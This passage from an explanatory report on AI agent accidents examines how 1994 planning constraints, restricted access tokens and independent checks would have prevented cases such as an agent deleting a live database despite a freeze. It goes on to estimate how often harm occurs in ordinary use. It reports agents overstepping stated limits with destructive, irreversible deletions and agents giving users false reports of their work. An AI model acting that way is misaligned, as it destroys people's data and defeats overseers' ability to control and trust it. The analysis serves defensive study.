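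| OpenAI evaluation | Not known | Yes, the limits of the evaluation | Yes, after containment failed | Not known |

Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints would have helped most where an agent pursued a goal past a stated limit. Lemkin's freeze could have been written as a constraint protecting every record in the live database. Weld and Etzioni's planner would then have rejected any command whose schema listed deleting a record. The same approach would have protected the password file in the tidying scenario, because the planner would have had to copy the file to tape or leave it alone. A language-model agent would need a guardrail to enforce these constraints.

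The constraints would not have corrected a wrong belief. A planner that believed the PocketOS volume contained only test data would have found no conflict with a constraint on live data and gone ahead with the deletion. The planner would also have needed a schema that listed the loss of the backups as an effect of the deletion. A stricter constraint, which protects anything that might be live data until the agent has checked, could have stopped both this deletion and the one by Claude Opus 5.

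Limiting access is a better defence against wrong beliefs. If the token had worked only for staging, Railway would have refused the call no matter what the agent believed. A planner that respects the constraints won't use its access for anything they forbid, but the constraints don't reduce that access.

The 1994 constraints cover changes to the world, so they don't apply to false reports an agent gives its user. Catching a false report requires an independent check, such as the programs in VeriHarm-Bench that inspect the files after the agent has finished.

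### How often it happens in ordinary use

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often agents cause harm in ordinary tasks. News reports cover accidents but not the tasks that went well, and benchmarks use tasks chosen because they might go wrong. Most of the documented accidents come from programming, so they are a poor guide to agents that handle mail or shopping.

The missing number is easy to identify. If s is the share of ordinary tasks that contain a trap, and t is the probability that an agent falls into one, then:

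rate of harm = s × t

With permission checks off, the average across all combinations of agent and model in OverEager-Bench was 10.8%. This is a rough estimate of t, the chance that an agent oversteps when a task contains a trap. No test has measured s, the share of ordinary tasks that contain a similar trap. The agent will overstep about once in 930 tasks if s is 1 in 100, and about once in 93,000 if s is 1 in 10,000.

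A user's own good experience is also limited evidence. If each task independently has probability p of causing harm, the probability of n tasks in a row without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So a user whose agent has completed 300 tasks without harm can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tasks without harm.

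The companies that run popular agents probably handle enough tasks to make such a count, but they would also have to find damage that users never notice or report, like the emptied file in VeriHarm-Bench.
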